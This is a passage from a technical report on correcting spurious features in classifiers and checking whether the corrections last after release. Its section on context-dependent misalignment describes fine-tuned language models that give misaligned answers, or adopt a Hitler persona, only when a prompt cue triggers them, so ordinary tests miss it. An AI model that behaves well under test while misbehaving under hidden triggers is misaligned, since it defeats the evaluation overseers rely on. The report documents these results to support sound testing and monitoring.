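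A last check is to test the edited model with prompts that invite the old behaviour, because an edit may hide that behaviour under ordinary conditions without removing it. Such a prompt raised the edited model's margin. The paper's main text says the margin passed the threshold for counting the behaviour as returned, but its appendix says the margin never reached that threshold.

### Comparing the methods on the same networks

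Developers also want to know which correction is likely to pass these tests. Delzer and Bender compared five on identical biased networks: deep feature reweighting, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). The first four have already appeared in this report. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested CFKD on most of the same tasks in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*.

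A *counterfactual* here is a copy of an image, altered as little as possible so that the network changes its prediction. CFKD works as follows:

1. A generative model makes counterfactuals of the training images.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developers train the network further on the enlarged dataset.

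For example, suppose a network uses the opacity of a watermark to judge whether people are smiling. The counterfactual of an unsmiling face may be the same face with a bolder watermark. The teacher still labels it as unsmiling, so the dataset gains an image from a rare group. Nobody has to identify the watermark beforehand, and the method can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the correlation between watermark and smile.

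Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks without pretraining on five tasks. In the synthetic task, the network judged the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. The other tasks, with their spurious features in parentheses, were to classify smiling (a watermark), blonde hair (gender), tumour tissue (the colour cast of each hospital's slides) and the growth stage of ovarian follicles (their size). They used only 1,000 images for each task except the follicles. In the versions shown here, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of each class, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. The table gives average group accuracy (%). Every method that needs group labels received the true ones.

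| Task | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blonde hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumours | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Four of the tasks also had a version in which only one group was rare. Across all nine datasets, CFKD ranked first on six, RR-ClArC on two and deep feature reweighting on one.

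The shortage of rare examples explains much of this ranking. On most tasks, deep feature reweighting had only 32 images to fit the last layer. On hair colour, it did not improve worst-group accuracy, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had nearly doubled it with far more data and a pretrained network. On the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images, deep feature reweighting came within about a point of CFKD. When Bender and colleagues varied the size of two of the datasets, deep feature reweighting and RR-ClArC failed with few images and improved quickly with more, but stayed below CFKD.

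The conditions also favoured CFKD in some ways. Deep feature reweighting works best on images the network has not trained on, but here it had to reuse training images. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it began with one that was already biased. CFKD used a second network, trained on balanced data, as its teacher in place of an expert. With four counterfactuals per image, a real expert would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for each dataset. However, the other methods had perfect group labels, which CFKD did not receive.

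Two controls suggest that the teacher's judgements matter. When a teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random on the squares task, accuracy fell to chance. Altering images with the same generative model but without a teacher raised accuracy by 11.8 points on the smiling task and 3.8 on squares, but did not raise it on the other three. The choice of generator also matters. With three older generators, CFKD did not improve the tumour classifier, and with two of them it made the classifier worse.

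Group labels are hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps showing which pixels influenced each prediction, and got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's. On the squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, even though the labels were worse. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to validation sets with two images per rare group.

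### Tuning and disagreement between benchmarks

That explanation points to a wider problem. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time gets both images right with a probability of 25%. If developers try 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is

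$$1-0.75^{20} \approx 99.7\%$$

Choosing the best setting would then be choosing at random, with a perfect score to support the choice.

Larger validation sets solve the statistical problem, but researchers usually choose the strength of a correction on validation data whose group labels already identify the spurious feature, or on images where they inserted the feature themselves. The published gain therefore measures how well a method works after someone has found the fault and collected examples of it. A developer who only suspects a fault should expect a smaller gain, as the large drop for JTT without group labels showed.

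Bender and colleagues propose *feedback accuracy* as a substitute. It is the share of counterfactuals generated from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, so it needs no group labels. But if the generator never alters the watermark, the teacher has no such changes to reject, and the score can be high while the fault remains. Developers can also exclude one known spurious feature from all tuning and use it only for the final test.

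Benchmarks also disagree about which method is best. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons often report mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the newest methods. Their own figures differ from those of Bender and colleagues, although the two papers share two authors and most of their results:

| Task | Deep feature reweighting in the 2025 paper | In the 2026 paper |
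|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair | 77.5% (second of five) | 73.1% (fourth of five) |
| Follicles | 73.3% (last of five) | 82.7% (second of five) |

Both papers report identical accuracies for the other four methods on these two tasks, so the one method's change of up to three places in the ranking probably came from how the researchers ran it. The second paper does not independently confirm CFKD's lead, because its results overlap with the first paper's and Bender helped to develop CFKD. Developers can use a ranking from another dataset to choose which method to try first, but it cannot replace a test on their own data.

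### A worked decision

Suppose two hospitals want a shared tumour detector, and their data resemble the second version of the tumour task. Healthy tissue comes equally from both, but 98% of the tumour images come from the first hospital. Delzer and Bender report these results, with 1,700 test images in each group:

| Method | Average group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.4 | 42.1 |
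| Deep feature reweighting | 81.8 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 75.1 | 54.9 |
| CFKD | 75.4 | 36.2 |

Neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average, so both are eliminated, although they won most of the other comparisons. The remaining three methods are within 0.8 points of each other on average group accuracy, with a standard error of about half a point. Group DRO leads by more than ten points on the worst group, with a standard error of about one point.

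Group DRO leads on the worst group but averages 82.8% on its other three groups, compared with 88.9% for deep feature reweighting. Group DRO is still the better candidate, because the worst group is probably tumours from the second hospital, where every error is a missed cancer. The hospitals should confirm this from each group's figures, because the two methods may have different worst groups.

The hospitals should not release the corrected network yet. It still misclassifies about a quarter of the images in its worst group, and the figures come from one biased starting network. In practice, the hospitals also would not have 1,700 test images per group. With two validation images from the worst group, Group DRO would get both right 57% of the time and deep feature reweighting 37% of the time, so the hospitals could easily pick the wrong method.

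They should next pay for about 100 more tumour images from the second hospital and keep them out of training, which would reduce the standard error for that group to about 4 points. They can then repeat the training with several random seeds and check whether changing only the colour cast of a slide still changes the diagnosis. If Group DRO still performs best and reaches a worst-group accuracy that doctors set beforehand, it can go on to the longer-training and relearning tests. Until then, the hospitals should not use the detector on slides from the second hospital.

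## Whether corrections last after release

A correction that passes every test before release can still fail later, because those tests cover only the data, sites and prompts the developers had at the time. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments that simulate a change in conditions, though one large study tests models on images from other hospitals. None of these studies followed a gradient-corrected model in everyday use, so they show how a correction can fail after release but not how often it does.

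### A second spurious feature

Most benchmarks contain one known spurious feature, whereas real photographs contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) therefore built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or rural background, next to an urban object such as a stop sign or a rural one such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, and both mismatch it in 0.25%.

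The table shows how many percentage points lower each network's accuracy is on mismatched images than on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data.

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
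| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Spectral decoupling, no labels | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the accuracy lost to a mismatched object, and correcting for the object alone doubled the accuracy lost to a mismatched background. Using labels for both features prevented this, but accuracy on images in the training proportions fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Spectral decoupling reduced the accuracy lost to a mismatched object without increasing the amount lost to a mismatched background. Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image and a classifier that weights each layer. It doesn't need these features labeled in individual images, but somebody has to know which features to alter.

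Another problem for methods that infer the groups from a partly trained network is that the network learns the two features at different times. After one epoch of ordinary training, its predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When one such method, EIIL, inferred groups after the first epoch, it reduced the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. When it inferred them after the second epoch, the background loss was 21.5 points and the object loss was 6.8.

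Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on the remaining feature, but a gap can also widen when that reliance stays the same. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this in a linear model where each feature agrees with the label with its own probability $\rho$, independently of the others. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight of evidence

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

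and classifies an image correctly if the evidence for the right class outweighs the evidence against it. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time ($s = 2.2$), and the background and the object each do so 95% of the time ($s = 2.9$). The next table gives the net evidence for the right class when the core feature is correct, so a negative number means an error.

| Test image | No correction | Object's influence removed | Both removed |
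|---|---|---|---|
| Object mismatched | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background mismatched | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both mismatched | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Once the object has no influence, it can no longer compensate for the background. The network then fails whenever the background is misleading, even though the background's weight hasn't changed. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can make the network misclassify a different group it had classified correctly. An operator who tracks only the worst group could therefore miss the damage. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every version of Group DRO did better when both features were mismatched.

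The proof assumes that the correction removes a feature's influence completely. In Alavi's simulations, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred when the feature was randomised in half of the training inputs. The theory also concerns edited training data. It explains one way that other corrections could produce the same effect, but doesn't show that they do.

A later experiment on UrbanCars gave worse results. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. Without correction, worst-group accuracy was 38.7%. PRISM, which asks a language model to name likely spurious features and then projects them out of CLIP's finished features, lowered it to 3.2%. When the researchers gave PRISM the true names of the spurious features, accuracy was still only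 17.7%.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the two features is responsible. The cosine between their directions is 0.58, so removing one direction leaves the other with about 81% of its length. But overall accuracy also fell, from 81.2% to 61.5% with the language model's suggestions, so PRISM probably removed useful information as well. Mertia and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 81.2% for their own method, which learns a linear map that separates similar images with different labels. The 81.2% figure needs checking because it is the same as the uncorrected classifier's overall accuracy.

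Language models can show similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that reducing one social bias sometimes reduced others and sometimes increased them. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) measures bias on nine attributes before and after training a model to eliminate gender bias alone, a design that operators could copy.

### Changes within the rare group

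Group DRO protects against a change in how common each group is, but it relies on the rare examples in training resembling those the network is given later. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the rare group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In Coloured MNIST, the digits in the rare group were upright in training and turned by 90° in testing.

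The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) without and with the change.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Method of Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1 → 65.9 | 73.6 → 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 → 91.7 | 95.1 → 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 → 59.8 | 90.4 → 72.1 |

The correction largely held on Waterbirds. Group DRO's apparent gain there disappeared once the dataset's labels were fixed, because the original labels marked three species of landbird as waterbirds. On CelebA, Group DRO lost nearly 30 points of worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy only fell from 92.6% to 92.4%, so an operator who monitored only the average would have missed the drop. Last-layer retraining had a similar loss on the CelebA worst group, falling from 80.7% to 50.3%.

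Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO by training on slightly altered activations. For each example in group $g$, their algorithm moves the last hidden layer's activation $z$ in the direction that most increases the loss, up to a distance of

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the group's size. The network then has to classify the altered activation correctly. Smaller groups get larger alterations because a few examples are a less reliable guide to the rest of the group. In the ordinary CelebA training data, the distance is about seven times as large for blond men as for women without blonde hair.

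This method reduced the fall on CelebA to 18 points, still a large drop. The experiment may overstate the effect of the missing training examples, because the test photographs changed too, and hair colour may be harder to judge when people wear glasses. But the result matters to an operator, whose users will not all look like the few rare examples in the training set.

### Other hospitals

The best evidence from outside a laboratory simulation comes from medical imaging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each model used ordinary training or one of five alternatives, including Group DRO. The spurious features were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined.

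For most tasks, the measure of fairness was the difference between two groups in the rate of missed disease. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and an adversarial method called DANN could close this gap on the Boston images while keeping overall performance about the same.

Models with small fairness gaps in Boston often had larger gaps at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared the gaps across models for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. In the other eight, it was at least moderate, and for fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, it was 0.98. These correlations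 cover many models, including uncorrected ones, so a negative value does not mean that each correction made a model less fair at the new site.

A gap can reappear even when no group's performance improves. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two groups' error rates, and $\Delta$ is the change between the old site and the new one, then

$$(e_1-e_2)_{\text{new}} = (e_1-e_2)_{\text{old}} + (\Delta e_1-\Delta e_2)$$

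One ordinarily trained model from Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at nearly the same rate, with a gap of −0.1 points. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The formula gives a new gap of 3.0 points, which matches the reported 3.2 within rounding. An operator who knows which group's errors rose can look for the cause in that group's images.

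DANN transferred best, with the smallest average gap relative to the fairest available model across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. It trains a second network to recognise the patient's group from the main network's features, and reverses that network's gradient before it reaches the features, so that they become less informative about the group. Yang and colleagues also found that choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This suggests that balancing error rates at one hospital can leave group information in the features, where it may have a different effect on other patients.

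However, removing that information is not always desirable, because sex directly causes some differences in disease risk, for example in breast cancer. Models that were fairer on the "no finding" label also had larger differences between groups in *calibration*, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most before it can judge whether a correction has lasted.

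### Behaviour that returns only in certain contexts

With language models, a change in the prompt alone can bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. The researchers then added a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for answers as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

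A simple calculation shows how the ordinary test can miss this. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are

$$m = b + cz$$

where $z$ is 1 if the prompt resembles the harmful training data and 0 otherwise. Ordinary helpful examples push $b$ down, and insecure code pushes $b + c$ up. With $b=-6$ and $c=5$, the model gives misaligned answers 0.2% of the time without the cue and 27% of the time with it. Adding more ordinary examples without the cue lowers $b$, but training can raise $c$ to compensate.

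The cue can also be a topic. When GPT-4o was trained on a recipe dataset in which 20% of the examples were poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

Context also matters for one of the original controls, the insecure code presented as educational. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions after training on this code. But when they presented the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

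Inoculation prompting created triggers of its own. In one experiment, the training answers matched details of Hitler's life, and models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models when they had no system prompt. Giving the models the same instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under instructions very similar to that prompt.

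The result also depended on which model wrote the training answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. When the same prompt appeared in testing, 21.6% of answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite prompts had no effect.

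These experiments changed the data or the prompts, so they do not directly test gradient-based corrections. Preventative steering should be tested the same way, because a prompt that moves the activations along the steering vector might bring the behaviour back. The GRAFT model that did not cheat even when told to is more encouraging, but that prompt named the behaviour explicitly.

### Further fine-tuning

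An operator may fine-tune a corrected model on new data that has nothing to do with the correction. Whether this undoes the correction should depend partly on whether the new data contain the old correlation. Take a core feature with a correlation of 0.5 with the label and a spurious one with a correlation of 0.6, independent of each other given the label. The correlation between the two features is then 0.3. If a correction has set the spurious weight to zero and left the core weight at 0.5, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the spurious weight is

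$$2\,(0.5\times0.3-0.6) = -0.9$$

One step of size 0.1 raises the spurious feature's weight from 0 to 0.09, and further steps continue to restore it. If the feature is unrelated to both the label and the core feature in the new data, the gradient is zero and the correction holds. A large network can change in more ways, so the example is a reason to inspect the new data, but it doesn't guarantee that a correction will last.

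Direct evidence would come from correcting a model, fine-tuning it on ordinary data, and measuring the concept before and after. The closest experiment by Dubiński and colleagues started with an uncorrected model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. Misalignment nearly disappeared on standard questions. With the coding prompt it fell to 0.41%, or about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with none from the original model. Because the ordinary data served as the correction, the experiment doesn't test whether an earlier correction would survive fine-tuning on such data.

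The evidence for gradient-based methods is harder to interpret because neither the gradient routing result nor the BLOCK-EM result isolates the effect of ordinary data on a corrected model. In the virology experiment with gradient routing, the retraining data included virology examples. BLOCK-EM failed under continued training on harmful data, which is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning.

### A procedure for operators

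The operator should keep the test sets from before release and never train on them. For an image classifier, these should include every combination of the known spurious features, because a single worst-group figure would not show that the UrbanCars networks became worse on some other groups. For a language model, they should include ordinary questions rewritten in the formats, subjects and system prompts of the fine-tuning data. If a cue produces misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has only a 34% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 730 answers.

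Old test sets cannot reveal changes in the people or images the model is used on. The operator therefore also needs a regular sample of recent cases with reliable labels, including extra cases from rare groups. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring patients' outcomes and the model's performance in clinics, both overall and for each group. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models, so a hospital should not assume that the developer has tested a model on patients like its own.

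Some changes should lead to a new test immediately:

| Change | What to test | Reported failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A new hospital or site | Each group's error rates on local cases | Fairness in Boston often did not carry over |
| New kinds of case in a rare group | Accuracy on those cases separately | Group DRO fell to 59.8% on blond men with glasses |
| A correction for another feature | Every combination of known features | Correcting the background worsened errors due to the object |
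| A new system prompt or output format | General questions in the new format | A request for Python strings brought misalignment back |
| Further fine-tuning | All the sets above, before and after | Misalignment returned during longer training with BLOCK-EM |

The list of known features will probably be incomplete. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers associate a watermark with cardboard cartons, and adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Operators should check recent errors for unlisted features and add any they find to the test sets.

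The operator should extract the concept direction again whenever training has changed the layer where it was measured, or any earlier layer. If only later layers have changed, the same input still gives the same activation there, so the operator only needs to measure the output's sensitivity again. A new camera or patient population is also a reason to estimate the direction again, because the old examples may no longer represent the concept well. If the new direction differs, the operator should repeat the sensitivity test along it. If the direction is the same but the behaviour has returned, the next step is to search for other features, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to do.

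If a model fails a test at only one site or under only one prompt, the operator can stop using it there and investigate before deciding whether to retrain. With 100 labelled cases, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a fall from 89% to 60% is clear evidence of a problem, but a fall of 3 points could easily be chance. Retraining is justified when the fall exceeds both the sampling error and a limit set before release, and the training data should then include examples of the cases that failed.

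If those examples are edited images, a person should check a sample of them for edits that changed the true class. In Alavi's linear model, the network can tolerate such errors in up to 12.5% of the edited images when the core feature is right 90% of the time and one uncorrected spurious feature is right 80% of the time. But with noiseless data and no weight penalty, a single bad edit among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. After retraining, the operator should rerun all the tests, because the network may have lost a feature that was compensating for another.
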